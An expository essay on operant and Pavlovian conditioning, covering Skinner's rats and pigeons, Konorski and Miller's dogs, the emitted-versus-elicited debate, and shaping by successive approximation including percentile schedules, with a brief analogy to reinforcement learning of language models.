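# Behavioral shaping, emitted behavior and instinctive drift in animal learning

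## Basic ideas: reward, repertoire and learning

Animals tend to repeat acts that have been rewarded. A hungry rat that gets food when it presses a lever will press the lever more often. This is operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an act change how often it occurs. Much of animal training relies on it, and trainers run into two difficulties. First, they can only reward something the animal has done. To teach an act the animal never performs, a trainer has to start with acts it does perform and reward closer and closer versions of the new one, a process called shaping. Second, some trained acts do not last. In instinctive drift, an animal learns an act and gets food by it for a while, then gradually shifts to the food-getting behavior of its own species, even though the trained act would still bring food.

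Similar problems arise in machine learning, where engineers use reward to train language models that already have a large repertoire of behavior. The vocabulary predates these models and comes mostly from work with rats and dogs.

### A rat and a lever

Skinner (1938), in *The Behavior of Organisms*, described experiments with white rats in a dark, soundproof box. A brass lever ran along one wall, eight to ten centimeters above the floor. To press it, a rat had to lift its forelegs, put one or both on the lever and push down with about ten grams of force. The press closed a switch, and a dispenser dropped a food pellet into a tray under the lever. Other psychologists called the apparatus the Skinner box, but Skinner never used that name. In the version for pigeons, a key on the wall replaces the lever, and the bird pecks it.

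The pellet is a reinforcer, a consequence that makes the act before it more frequent. Food is a reinforcer for a hungry rat because the rat presses more often when food follows. A stimulus that leaves the rate of pressing unchanged is not a reinforcer, however attractive it looks to the experimenter. Hunger also matters, so Skinner fed the rats once a day for a fixed time and ran the experiments at the usual feeding hour.

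Skinner measured the rate of response. Each press moved a pen up one notch on a slowly moving strip of paper, so a steeper line meant faster pressing. In six years he collected about two million responses this way, and for nearly all of them he knew only the time since the previous one. Recording so little made the work possible for one person, but it left out the rat's other behavior, which is what changes in instinctive drift.

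An untrained rat exploring the box presses the lever from one to ten or more times an hour, and more than 99% of rats press it at least once. The rate at which an act occurs before any reinforcement is called its operant level. Skinner chose lever pressing partly because rats did it often enough to be reinforced with food, but not so often that a later increase would be hard to see, as it would be with running or rearing up.

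The record of one slow rat illustrates this. It had already learned to go to the tray at the sound of the dispenser. On the first day that the lever worked, it pressed after five minutes and got a pellet, with no visible effect. The second press came 51½ minutes later, the third 47½ minutes after that, and the fourth after another 25 minutes. Then the gaps shrank to 43, 21, 28, 10, 10 and 15 seconds. The rat learned in a couple of minutes, after more than two hours in which there was almost no pressing for the food to reinforce.

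This rat was the slowest learner among 75. Twenty of them reached nearly their full rate of pressing after a single pellet. Three further rats pressed only about once an hour and had learned nothing after three hours, when Skinner stopped. Three animals are too few to establish how a low operant level is related to failure, especially since the slowest learner had pressed hardly more often than they did. But the result is what one would expect if learning is delayed mainly because the rat rarely presses, rather than because it learns little from each rewarded press.

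Skinner concluded that the strength of an act under this kind of training "cannot begin at zero", since the animal must perform the act at least once untrained before food can follow it. He called such behavior emitted, meaning that observers can find no stimulus in the surroundings that triggers it, not that it has no cause. Elicited behavior, by contrast, is a response to a particular stimulus, such as the eyelid closing when a cinder gets in the eye. The Polish researchers Jerzy Konorski and Stefan Miller disputed whether an act must be emitted in this sense before reward can strengthen it.

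A learner's repertoire is the set of behaviors it produces with more than negligible probability. For a rat in a box, this includes sniffing, rearing, gnawing, grooming and, occasionally, pressing a lever. The repertoire has no sharp boundary, and what counts as part of it depends on how long the experimenter is willing to wait. An act that occurs once an hour is available to an experimenter who waits all afternoon, but practically absent in a twenty-minute session.

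Besides occasionally pressing the lever, the hungry rat could seize, chew and swallow a pellet without training. It had also learned, over 50 to 200 free pellets, that the sound of the dispenser meant food in the tray. Skinner thought this training was essential to the quick results. Without it, the press would not be reinforced until the rat tasted the food, and even a short delay weakens the effect of a reinforcer. An animal can therefore bring earlier training as well as inborn behavior to a new task.

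### A dog and a metronome

In *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927), the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov described a dog that had come to expect food after the sound of a metronome. A small operation had moved the opening of a salivary duct to the outside of the skin so that the experimenter could count drops of saliva. Saliva started to flow nine seconds after the metronome began to beat, and eleven drops came in 45 seconds. The dog also turned toward the place where its food usually appeared and licked its lips.

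In Pavlovian conditioning, also called classical conditioning, a signal that predicts food or some other important event comes to produce behavior. The event follows the signal whatever the animal does, so the dog, unlike the rat, did not have to do anything to get its food.

The two arrangements also differ in which behavior they can change. Donahoe (2014), in *Evocation of Behavioral Change by the Reinforcer is the Critical Event*, notes that the metronome gained control of salivation, a response that food already produced, whereas a pellet can strengthen lever-pressing, chain-pulling or running, depending on which of them it follows. Operant reinforcement can select from the animal's whole repertoire, while a Pavlovian signal gives an existing response a new trigger.

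Some of that repertoire is innate, meaning the animal does not have to learn it. When Pavlov put food into a dog's mouth, saliva came within one or two seconds. He called such reactions inborn reflexes and suggested "species reflexes" as another name, because they are characteristic of the species rather than the individual. Innate behavior can also be more elaborate than a reflex. Oxford University Press's *Glossary* for a textbook on learning, for example, defines a fixed action pattern as an innate sequence of behavior that is triggered by a specific stimulus and continues to its end regardless of the immediate consequences.

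"Species-typical" is the more cautious term. It means that members of a species generally behave in a certain way, and it leaves open how each of them came to do so. An experiment that Pavlov reported shows why this caution is useful. A colleague, Dr. Zitovich, took young puppies from their mother and fed them only milk. When they were a few months old, he showed them bread and meat, and they did not salivate. They began to salivate at the sight of these foods only after eating them several times. Part of a dog's salivation at the sight of meat is therefore learned, though most people would take it for pure instinct.

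In practice, the two kinds of conditioning are hard to separate. Donahoe points out that whenever food arrives, the animal has just perceived something and has just been doing something. A rat that presses a lever for pellets sees or touches the lever and hears the dispenser before each pellet, so the operant experiment also contains a Pavlovian pairing. Similarly, Pavlov's dog was always doing something when the food came. Donahoe concludes that a single learning process underlies both procedures, and that the results differ because a signal reliably precedes the food in Pavlovian conditioning, while an act does in operant conditioning.

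That conclusion also assumes that learning works from moment to moment. Other theorists have proposed that it works from correlations over longer stretches of time. Even without that assumption, operant experiments contain Pavlovian pairings, and experimenters have seldom measured their effects. A trainer therefore cannot assume that an animal working for food does something because food rewarded that act.

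Skinner tested whether food alone would revive lever-pressing in a rat that had almost stopped pressing after a long period without food. He first released three pellets into the tray with the lever disconnected, and the rat pressed only five times in the next 18 minutes. He then let three presses earn a pellet each and disconnected the lever again. This time a substantial run of pressing followed. Food therefore had to follow the press to revive lever-pressing in this rat, though the result may differ for other acts in other species.

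### When the food stops

Extinction is the decline of a learned act when its reinforcer stops. Skinner gave four rats about a hundred rewarded presses each and disconnected the dispenser the next day. The rats pressed fast at first, then in bursts separated by lulls, and by the end of an hour the rate had dropped to roughly the operant level. There was no reason for it to fall further, because the exploring that produced the first presses had never depended on pellets.

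The same thing happens with a Pavlovian signal. Pavlov sounded the metronome for 30 seconds at a time, every two minutes, and gave no food. By the last of these trials the dog produced only three drops of saliva, after a 13-second delay.

Neither animal had lost what it had learned. After 23 minutes of rest without food, Pavlov's dog gave six drops of saliva after five seconds. One of Skinner's rats went back into the box two days after extinction and began pressing the lever many times faster than it had at the end of extinction. Pavlov inferred that extinction suppresses the learned connection without destroying it. Skinner thought the idea of suppression unwarranted and preferred to describe only the change in rate. Both men reported the recovery, which shows that a behavior can disappear without being permanently removed.

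Extinction and instinctive drift can look alike because a trained behavior fades in both. The decline is easy to understand in extinction because reinforcement has stopped. In drift, reinforcement is still available, and the animal loses food by changing its behavior.

### A model trained on text, then by reward

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. Developers build one in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of an enormous quantity of writing, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next piece a higher probability. Nobody scores the model on whether it is helpful or correct. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, can continue almost any kind of text, such as a recipe, a proof, a quarrel or a computer program.

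To answer a question, the model draws one piece of text after another according to its probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Researchers call these probabilities the model's policy, and they speak of any system that chooses among possible outputs or actions as having a policy.

Reinforcement learning, the stage that uses reward, starts from there. The model samples several answers to a question, and a scorer rates each one. The scorer may be a program that checks the final number or runs the code, or a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The algorithm then uses a rule called a policy gradient to change the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The cycle repeats over many questions.

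If the model samples eight answers to a problem and two are right, the update makes those two more likely next time. If all eight are wrong, the batch contains no right answer to strengthen. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering correctly will produce a right answer in fewer than one in a hundred such batches. Its trainers are then in much the same position as Skinner was with the three rats that hardly ever pressed the lever.

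The base model's probability of giving a certain answer thus corresponds to an operant level, and the things it says with more than negligible probability correspond to a repertoire. The comparison is loose in at least one respect that matters for drift. A pellet is a reinforcer, but it also makes a rat seize, chew and swallow, and the lever and the tray become signals for it. A score is only a number in a calculation, and in the simple setup described here the model never encounters it.

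For both animals and models, we can ask what behavior a learner must already have before reward can work, and what later happens to that behavior. A rat that has learned to press a lever still gnaws and explores, and a model that has learned to solve equations can still produce much of what it learned from text. The older behavior does not always interfere, but it sometimes displaces the act that the trainer rewarded.

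## Konorski and Miller's dogs: must an act occur before it can be rewarded?

Konorski and Miller were medical students in Warsaw when they came across a French translation of Pavlov's lectures in 1927. In *Study of behavior*, an essay he wrote around 1970, Konorski (2013) recalled that the two friends set up their own small conditioning laboratory. Their results interested Pavlov, who invited them to Leningrad, and Konorski stayed there for two years. They had found that they could lift a dog's leg themselves and then reward the dog, without waiting for it to lift the leg on its own.

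### Lifting the leg for the dog

Konorski and Miller (1937) described several versions of the experiment. In one, a dog stood in a laboratory stand and the experimenters gave its leg a weak electric shock. The dog raised the leg and got food. After a few repetitions it began raising the leg without any shock, as soon as it was in the stand.

They then considered two ways to continue. If the experimenters fed the dog after every lift, it would lift the leg as often as it could and the shock would become unnecessary. If they fed it only after lifts that followed a shock, the other lifts would die out because they brought no food. The dog's reaction to the shock would also weaken, which is surprising because that reaction brought the food. Konorski and Miller argued that the shock would become a signal for food, as Pavlov's metronome had, and that the reaction to food would suppress the defensive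 one. They cited older experiments by Maria Erofeeva, in which dogs came to treat a shock in this way.

The shock was also unnecessary, even at the start of training. An experimenter could lift the dog's leg and then feed the dog. In the version closest to Skinner's work with rats, the experimenter struck a lever with the dog's paw and then fed the dog. The dog had shown no interest in the lever, and Konorski and Miller thought the dog would never have struck it unaided. After this training, the dog struck the lever by itself.

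The 1937 paper is mostly an argument with Skinner and gives no counts of dogs or feedings. The statement that the dog would never have struck the lever is a judgment, since its operant level was not measured, and some of Skinner's rats took an hour to press once. An attempt to repeat the leg-lifting experiment in Pavlov's laboratory gave unclear results. But the argument requires only that the experimenters produced the first movements they followed with food, which they did, so it holds even if the dog's operant level was not exactly zero.

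### What Skinner had claimed

Konorski and Miller were responding to Skinner (1935), *Two Types of Conditioned Reflex and a Pseudo Type*. Skinner called operant conditioning Type I and Pavlovian conditioning Type II. Konorski and Miller had used the opposite numbering since 1928, so the names operant and Pavlovian are less ambiguous.

Skinner recognized that both can happen at once. If an animal gets food only when it turns toward a light, it will turn toward the light more often and also begin to salivate at it.

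In 1935 Skinner already held that a rewarded act, unlike a Pavlovian reaction, must occur before it can be conditioned. He also made the stronger claim that training by reward could not add to an animal's stock of reflexes. He still regarded lever pressing as a reflex, an "investigatory" reaction elicited by the lever, and he thought food strengthened this existing connection. After training, the same stimulus would elicit the same act, only more strongly.

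The dogs' behavior does not fit this account. If food had strengthened the connection between shock and leg-lifting, the dog should have lifted its leg more reliably when shocked. Instead, it began to lift its leg without a shock. And when the experimenter moved the leg by hand, there was no eliciting stimulus.

Konorski and Miller thought Skinner had been misled because the lever played two roles. It prompted the rat to explore, and it was also the most conspicuous part of the place where the rat was fed. If the rat first pressed the lever because it prompted exploration, and later because it was part of the feeding place, Skinner's recorder would show only that the rat was pressing more often.

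In Konorski and Miller's explanation, the whole situation first becomes a signal for food. But food comes only when the leg goes up, so eventually only the stand together with the sensations of a raised leg remains a signal. Pavlov's principles cover everything up to this point. Then the dog starts raising its leg itself, which Konorski and Miller regarded as a new phenomenon outside those principles. They listed the conditions under which it appeared, but this does not explain why an animal should perform a movement because the movement has come to signal food.

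Konorski and Miller also believed that this kind of training worked only on the muscles that move the body. Skinner had imagined a case in which a light causes a little salivation and food then strengthens it. They said this was impossible because saliva comes from a gland, so in their view reward could not strengthen salivation, however often it occurred.

### Skinner's reply

In his 1937 reply, Skinner gave up the idea that a rewarded act needs an eliciting stimulus. He now called elicited responses, such as salivation, "respondents" and emitted ones "operants". He added that stimuli nearly always come to matter after conditioning. For example, if pressing a lever brings food only while a light is on, a rat learns to press mainly when it is on. In Skinner's terms, the light sets the occasion for the press without eliciting it.

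A year later, *The Behavior of Organisms* defined an operant as an act that occurs without any correlated stimulus that observers can detect, even if some stimulus could force a movement of the same form. By this definition, the dogs' later leg lifts were operants because they came without a shock, even though a shock can force the leg up.

Skinner also argued there that reward cannot train a reflex as long as it remains a reflex. If food follows every leg lift that a shock produces, it also follows every shock, which is Pavlov's arrangement. Konorski and Miller had said much the same about a dog fed only after shocks. By 1938 the two sides were closer than the tone of their papers suggests. Skinner kept only one requirement from 1935, that the act occur before food can follow it.

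The word "emitted" came from a different dispute. Many researchers assumed that every act had an eliciting stimulus, even if nobody had found it. Skinner called this "an unsatisfactory appeal to ignorance". He doubted that anyone would find a stimulus that makes a person sing a song the way a cinder makes the eye close. He wanted a word for behavior that he could count and study without knowing what set it off. He accepted that such behavior has origins, but he placed them outside the environment, where an experimenter could not see them and, he thought, did not need to. Others took the word to mean something more definite, and Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) summarized his theory as one in which reinforcers automatically strengthen behavior that arises unpredictably.

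Skinner grew less comfortable with the word "emitted". In *About Behaviorism* (1974) he wrote that it might be better to say an operant response "appears", since emission may suggest that the behavior was already inside the animal. He still defended the word, pointing out that light is not inside a hot filament before the filament emits it. In *The Behavior of Organisms at Fifty* he recalled this defense and then dropped the word, writing that an operant response "was not emitted; it simply occurred."

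The answer that the act "simply occurred" would hardly have satisfied Konorski, who wanted to know what happens in the brain when a dog first lifts its own leg. In his late essay he compared Skinner to a chemist who describes the reactions of compounds and ignores molecules. His complaint is reasonable, but the dog must still lift its leg before food can reward the lift.

### What the dogs refute

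The statement that behavior must be emitted before reward can strengthen it conflates three claims: that the act must occur, that it must occur without anyone prompting or forcing it, and, most strongly, that nothing in the situation produces it.

It is almost a matter of logic that an act must occur before it can be rewarded, because a consequence has to be a consequence of something. Every feeding in Warsaw followed a raised leg, although "act" is a slightly strained word for the lifts made by the experimenter's hand. When the dog first raised the leg by itself, food had not yet followed a lift of its own. The dog may have gradually begun to help the experimenter, by shifting its weight or tensing the leg, so that food followed some small effort of its own. Or, as Konorski and Miller believed, the sensations of a raised leg may have become a signal for food, and the dog then raised its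 leg to produce them. The 1937 paper doesn't provide enough evidence to choose between these explanations. In either case, food could strengthen the dog's own lift only after the dog had made one, but earlier feedings may have helped to cause that first lift.

Konorski and Miller's dogs show that an act need not always occur spontaneously before it can be rewarded. The experimenters did not wait for a dog to lift its leg, and ordinary trainers often use similar shortcuts.

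A trainer can lure a dog into sitting by holding food above its nose and moving the food backward. As the dog's head follows the food, its hindquarters go down, and the trainer gives it the food. Luring works only for movements that an animal will make in pursuit of something it wants. Physical guidance, as when an adult closes a child's hand around a spoon and moves it to the child's mouth, most closely resembles Konorski and Miller's method. It works only for parts of the body that another person can hold and move, so a trainer cannot use it to make a dog bark.

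Prompting is broader and includes any added cue that already produces the act, such as pointing at the correct picture or telling a person what to do. The trainer usually has to withdraw the prompt gradually, or the learner may keep waiting for it. A dog fed only for lifts that follow a shock is an extreme example, because the training gives it no reason to lift its leg at other times.

A learner that can copy what it sees can perform an act for the first time by imitation, without any handling. People often do this. A child who watches someone open a latch, for example, may open it on the first attempt and can then be rewarded immediately.

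These methods rely on an act the learner can already perform under other conditions. A dog that never lifts its leg in the stand will still lift it when something hurts its foot. So even if an act's operant level in a bare box is close to zero, a trainer may be able to obtain it easily in another situation. When nothing produces the whole act, the trainer can still reward rough approximations to it.

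### Domjan's objection

Later researchers have been most critical of the claim that nothing in the situation produces the act. In *Elicited versus emitted behavior*, the psychologist Michael Domjan (2016) argued for abandoning the contrast between elicited and emitted behavior altogether, because it depends on an outdated view of Pavlovian conditioning and conflicts with the evidence about operant behavior. He added that the contrast could be kept by calling behavior "elicited" if Pavlovian training produced it and "emitted" if operant training did, but that these definitions would be circular.

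Skinner thought Pavlovian conditioning mainly concerned glands and internal organs. Researchers have since found that pigeons will peck a lit key, and rats will lick and gnaw a lever, simply because the key or lever signals food. Pecking keys and pressing levers were the standard examples of operant behavior. Much of this detail comes from *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026).

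On the operant side, they argue, much as Donahoe does, that a rewarded act always occurs in the presence of particular stimuli. Some researchers tried to avoid this by having rats push a single rod either left or right, so that both acts involved the same object. But the two movements still expose the rat to different spatial cues. Such cues start to gain control over the act as soon as training begins, before the experimenter deliberately teaches any discrimination. An act may therefore look spontaneous only because the observer has not noticed what it depends on.

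Lewon and Domjan also accuse Skinner of inconsistency. On the same page of his 1938 book, he said that operants appear spontaneously and that they usually acquire a relation to earlier stimuli. A defender can fairly reply that "acquire" implies that the relation comes later. An act can start without an identifiable stimulus and come under the control of one through training. Donahoe likewise reads Skinner as accepting that the environment controls operants, while holding that experimenters often don't need to specify how. Skinner even wrote in 1953, in a passage Lewon and Domjan quote, that spontaneity must yield ground as scientific analysis advances. This makes his position consistent but concedes a good deal to Domjan, because if "emitted" means only that nobody has identified the stimulus, it describes what the observer knows rather than a kind of behavior.

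The charge of circularity can also be answered by classifying acts with a test instead of by how the animal learned them. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* recommends the omission procedure, in which performing the act cancels or delays the food. If the animal keeps performing the act anyway, this is strong evidence that something in the situation is eliciting it. But the results can be a matter of degree. Lewon and Domjan describe pigeons that had earned food by pecking and then lost food whenever they pecked. The pigeons pecked slightly less but continued for over a thousand trials.

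A defender might instead take "emitted" to mean flexible. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* interprets Skinner's distinction this way. Ideally, a trainer can strengthen any of a range of acts with any of a variety of reinforcers. Learning in the spinal cord probably fails this standard, because a trainer cannot choose whether a given outcome will train a leg to bend or to straighten. The dogs meet it better, because Konorski and Miller could use food to train a leg lift, which food does not ordinarily cause.

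Lewon and Domjan's proposal allows for this flexibility. They would describe any behavior by how reliably it occurs after particular events and how far its consequences can change it. Closing the eye when a cinder enters it is highly reliable and hard to change with food, while an untrained rat's lever pressing is irregular and easy to change. A dog's leg-lift can be both reliable and easy to change, since a shock dependably produces it and food can still make it frequent when there is no shock.

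## Skinner's pigeon and dog: shaping by successive approximation

In 1943 Skinner and two graduate students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, taught a pigeon to bowl. They were in Minneapolis doing secret wartime research on pigeon-controlled guidance systems, and they had time to spare while the government considered their next steps. The bird had to use its beak to swipe a small wooden ball down a miniature alley into toy pins. According to Pryor's *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping*, Skinner disconnected the feeder's switch and worked the feeder himself. He first gave the pigeon food for looking at the ball, then only for touching it, and then only for pecking it harder. Very soon the pigeon was knocking the ball all over the box.

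Skinner later wrote that "the result amazed us," in a passage quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* (2022). The result impressed Breland so much that he gave up a career in psychology to train animals commercially.

The amazement is a little odd, because Skinner had been rewarding animals for years, but Peterson (2001), in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, notes that an apparatus had always delivered the food until that day in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill. The apparatus delivered food only after a complete press, whereas a person working the switch by hand can reward half a press, or a glance at the lever, and then require more for the next reward. Skinner's 1937 reply to Konorski and Miller gave the impression that he had already trained rats to press a lever this way. Some forty years later he admitted that he hadn't, though he had been "sure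 it could be done."

In shaping, the trainer rewards successive approximations to a target act. The trainer gives food only for acts that come close enough to the target, and raises the standard as the animal improves. The word "shaping" first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article *How to Teach Animals*, and machine-learning engineers later borrowed it. Zookeepers now depend on the method. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* lists grizzly bears that allow keepers to take blood samples and antelopes that walk into crates.

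### Agnes and the wall

The 1951 article included instructions for teaching a dog to hold its head high. The trainer picks out a horizontal line on the far wall and gives food the moment the dog's head rises above it. Once the head crosses that line more often, the trainer picks a slightly higher one. Later the trainer can favor clockwise turns made with the head up, until the dog does a kind of dance step. Skinner thought a single session should be enough.

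Skinner had probably never trained a dog this way. Peterson found no sign that he had, or that he had watched anyone else do it, although Breland and his wife Marian were training dogs by then and may have told him how well it went. Joseph Roddy, a writer for the American picture magazine *LOOK*, read the article, doubted it and asked for photographs. He brought a young Dalmatian named Agnes. When Skinner asked what the dog should do, Roddy said she should run up the wall.

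Skinner used the photographer's flash in the training. Agnes first learned that a small cube of beef followed every flash. This kept the flash from frightening her and made it a conditioned reinforcer, a stimulus that strengthens behavior because it has regularly come before food. A flash can coincide with the top of a jump, while meat takes a second or two to reach a dog. Using the flash also meant that every rewarded jump was photographed.

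The session took place in the apartment of Charles Ferster, one of Skinner's students. Skinner put horizontal stripes on the wall to help him judge height, and he triggered the flash when Agnes reached high enough. Within twenty minutes she was running up the wall. Ferster then taught her to step on the pedal of a kitchen wastebasket and pop the lid open, again with the flash as the reinforcer. *LOOK* published the pictures in May 1952.

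Peterson admires the demonstration but thinks Skinner was lucky in two ways. First, Agnes was a Dalmatian, and a writer in the American Kennel Club's magazine has described jumping up as an almost incorrigible habit of the breed. Peterson doubts that every kind of dog would have gone so high in twenty minutes, though he calls this an empirical question, and a demonstration with one dog can't settle it. Second, the stripes seem to have helped Agnes as well as Skinner. In the photographs she appears to be jumping at the highest stripe. Many trainers now deliberately teach a dog to touch a target and then move the target up the wall, and Peterson guesses that Skinner could have finished in five or ten minutes that way.

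Nobody recorded Agnes's operant level, meaning how often and how high she jumped before the session. Her success within twenty minutes could therefore reflect a powerful method, a dog that already jumped almost as required, or both. The wastebasket is slightly better evidence for the method, since an untrained Dalmatian is probably less likely to step on a pedal than to jump.

### Getting a pigeon to peck a spot

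In *Science and Human Behavior*, a textbook first published in 1953, Skinner (2014) explains the quickest way to train a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall of its box. The trainer first gives the bird food whenever it turns slightly toward the spot, wherever it is in the box. Once the bird turns that way more often, the trainer withholds food until it makes a small movement toward the spot, and then rewards only positions closer and closer to it. When the bird is standing in front of the spot, it has to move its head slightly forward to get food. Finally, it gets food only when its beak touches the spot.

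This usually takes two or three minutes with a hungry bird that is already used to the box and to eating from its tray. A trainer who simply waits for a pigeon to peck the spot may have to wait hours, days or weeks.

Waiting for the full peck also does less to reinforce the movements that lead up to it. The bird has to turn, walk over and raise its head before it pecks, and food strengthens each of these movements more when it comes right after that movement than when it comes after the peck. In shaping, the trainer gives food right after each movement in turn.

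Skinner says that the probability of the final act may be zero at first. Shaping can still begin because the trainer first rewards a slight turn of the body, which pigeons make often.

### Why rewarding one height leads to greater ones

Shaping can produce new behavior only if the effect of food spreads to acts that resemble the rewarded one, including acts the animal has not yet performed. If food strengthened only the exact movement it followed, a pigeon fed for raising its head five centimeters would keep raising it to that height, and the trainer would never see it rise to six.

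Reinforcing one response also strengthens similar ones, an effect sometimes called response induction. Skinner considered the question of why this happens a "pseudo problem". He argued that observers divide behavior into units and are then surprised when the animal's behavior doesn't follow those divisions. Raising the head five centimeters and raising it six use the same neck muscles in nearly the same way. If food strengthens the shared components, it strengthens every act that contains them. He suggested treating these components as atoms of behavior, which might never occur alone. Speech was his best example, since a speaker makes a huge number of words from a small set of sounds.

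This explains why there should be some spread, but a trainer cannot use it to predict how much. Skinner conceded that psychologists lacked adequate tools for dealing with the continuity of behavior. Unless someone can identify the shared components in advance, a trainer can learn whether two acts have enough in common only by rewarding one and watching the other.

A simple calculation shows how much a little induction can do. Suppose a trainer records the height of a pigeon's head once a second, and the heights follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures their spread, and about two-thirds of the heights lie within one standard deviation of the average. The trainer wants the head at least four standard deviations above the average, which happens about once in 31,600 observations, or once in nearly nine hours.

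Instead of waiting, the trainer rewards the highest fifth of the heights the pigeon already reaches, which are those more than 0.84 standard deviations above the average. Assume that this shifts the whole distribution up until its average is at the old cutoff, without changing the spread. The trainer then rewards the top fifth of the new distribution, and so on. The table gives heights in standard deviations above the original average.

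| Rounds completed | Average height | Cutoff for the top fifth | How often the target occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.68 | 1 in 1,260 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 2.52 | 1 in 97 |
| 3 | 2.52 | 3.37 | 1 in 14 |
| 4 | 3.37 | 4.21 | 1 in 4 |

After four rounds the pigeon reaches the target in about a quarter of observations, so the trainer can reward the target itself without feeding the bird less often than before. If each round takes fifty observations, this takes two hundred observations and about forty feedings, and the pigeon never has to do anything that is rare for it at the time.

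The number of rounds depends on these assumptions. If each round moved the average to the mean of the rewarded heights, which is 1.40 standard deviations up, three rounds would be enough. But if the spread shrank by more than about a fifth in each round, the average would never reach the target, because the steps would shrink too quickly. Shaping therefore depends on the animal continuing to vary what it does. A bell curve also has no upper limit, whereas the length of a pigeon's neck limits how high it can raise its head.

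### A rule for raising the standard

A trainer working by eye has to guess where the top fifth begins, and the guess goes out of date as the animal improves. Shaping is also difficult to study because raising the standard requires the animal to do better but also gives it less food for a while. Either could explain a change in its behavior.

Platt (1973) developed a way to separate the two, now known as a percentile schedule. The experimenter decides what share of responses should earn food, w, and keeps a record of the last m responses. The next response earns food if it exceeds the k-th lowest of those m, where

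k = (m + 1)(1 − w).

The formula comes from counting gaps. Nine earlier responses, ranked in order, leave ten gaps where the next one could fall, with one below the lowest, one above the highest and eight in between. If the animal's behavior hasn't changed and there are no ties, the next response is equally likely to fall in any of them. To reward a fifth of responses, the experimenter should therefore reward those that fall in the top two gaps, above the eighth-lowest response. The formula gives the same cutoff, k = 10 × 0.8 = 8.

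Suppose the pigeon's last nine head heights, from lowest to highest, were 41, 43, 44, 46, 47, 49, 50, 52 and 55 millimeters. The eighth lowest is 52, so the pigeon gets food only if its next height is more than 52. If it reaches 56, it gets food, 56 goes into the record, and the oldest height drops out. If the oldest was 43, the eighth lowest is now 55, so the standard has automatically risen by three millimeters.

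The choice of m is a compromise, because a record with very few responses gives a crude estimate of what the animal usually does, while one with too many includes behavior the animal has abandoned. The standard then lags behind the animal's current behavior.

Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers (1993), in *Response acquisition*, used the method on 30 rats. Each rat had two levers and could press the left one any number of times before a press on the right one ended the trial. For at least 15 sessions, a random third of trials ended with a food pellet, regardless of what the rat had done on the left lever. The average run stayed at about three left presses.

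The experimenters then set a target of 12 presses. They compared each run with those of the previous 24 that were on the same side of the target, so they judged short runs against other short runs. A run earned food if it was closer to 12 than about two-thirds of these. With twelve runs to compare, for instance, k, the number of runs the new one had to beat, came to 8.71, which they rounded to 9. A third of trials still ended with food, and only the selection of those trials had changed. The average run rose to about ten presses, and 29 of the 30 rats ended up near the target.

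The rats got no extra food for making longer runs. With one pellet every three trials, a pellet took about nine left presses at three presses a run and about thirty at ten. Because the standard depended on each rat's own recent behavior, a rat that kept making short runs would still have been rewarded on a third of its trials, with much less work. If animals respond only to overall rates of reward, as some theories hold, the runs should have stayed short. The result favors the moment-to-moment view of reinforcement that Donahoe's argument relies on, in which food strengthens whatever just happened, even if the animal is worse off in the long run. Galbicka and colleagues left open whether theories based on overall reward need replacing or only supplementing.

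Galbicka, in *Shaping in the 21st century*, later recommended percentile schedules for use outside the laboratory. Two trainers using the same rule would set the same standard, and it would still fit what each learner can do, which is an advantage over judging by eye. But the rule only works for responses that can be ranked on a single scale, such as head heights or lengths of runs. Turning toward a spot, walking to it and pecking it can't be ranked this way, so a person still has to decide their order. The standard also drops if performance does, so a rat whose runs are getting worse still earns food for the best of them.

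Parents sometimes apply a similar rule without meaning to. Skinner describes a busy mother who doesn't answer her three-year-old's quiet requests but does reply when the child raises its voice. The child becomes louder on average, the mother gets used to the new level, and then only still louder calls get her attention. Her standard therefore stays a little above the child's current behavior, about where a good trainer would set it.

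### Steps that are too large or too slow

The most direct evidence on the size and speed of steps comes from Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues (1980), in *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck*. Their pigeons pecked at a response area ten inches wide, and only pecks at certain places earned grain. The experimenters moved those places in steps to draw the pecking back and forth across the area. They varied the size of the steps from half an inch to three inches, and the length of each step from 25 to 400 reinforcers. They made some comparisons between birds and others within the same bird.

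Every step size worked, and larger steps moved the pecking further. Giving more reinforcers at each step made little difference, since 25 did about as well as 400. Eckerman and colleagues concluded that a trainer should take fairly large steps and move through them quickly. Crossing ten inches in half-inch steps with 400 reinforcers at each would take 20 steps and 8,000 feedings, while three-inch steps with 25 reinforcers at each would take four steps and 100 feedings.

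This result does not necessarily conflict with the usual advice to go gradually, because whether three inches is a large step depends on how widely a bird's pecks already scatter. If some already land three inches away, the bird will soon find the new place. The experiment also did not reach a step size at which shaping failed, so it does not show where the limit is. And these birds already knew how to peck and only had to do it somewhere else, which is probably easier than learning a movement with a new form.

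If a step is too large, the animal almost never meets the new standard. Suppose the trainer in the head-height example asks for three standard deviations above the mean right after the first feeding. The pigeon raises its head that high about once in 740 observations, so at one observation a second it would go about twelve minutes between feedings. Meanwhile, raising its head slightly no longer earns food, so that behavior undergoes extinction and the progress already made starts to disappear. The trainer then has to lower the standard to something the bird still does and build up again.

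Shaping can also fail if the trainer goes too slowly. Animals stop being hungry after eating enough, so a trainer who gives too much food during the early steps may have an animal that won't work for food in the later ones. A bird that had received 400 reinforcers at one location moved on about as readily as one that had received 25, although trainers plausibly worry that an animal rewarded too long at one stage will get stuck there, since long practice might reduce the variation that shaping needs. At least for where pigeons peck, the main drawback of slow steps seems to be wasted time and grain.

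### Where the peck comes from

Skinner compared shaping to sculpting in clay. An observer could trace a finished figure back to the original lump through stages as small as one likes without finding a point where it suddenly appeared, even though the figure may seem entirely new. He thought trained acts were continuous with earlier behavior in the same way.

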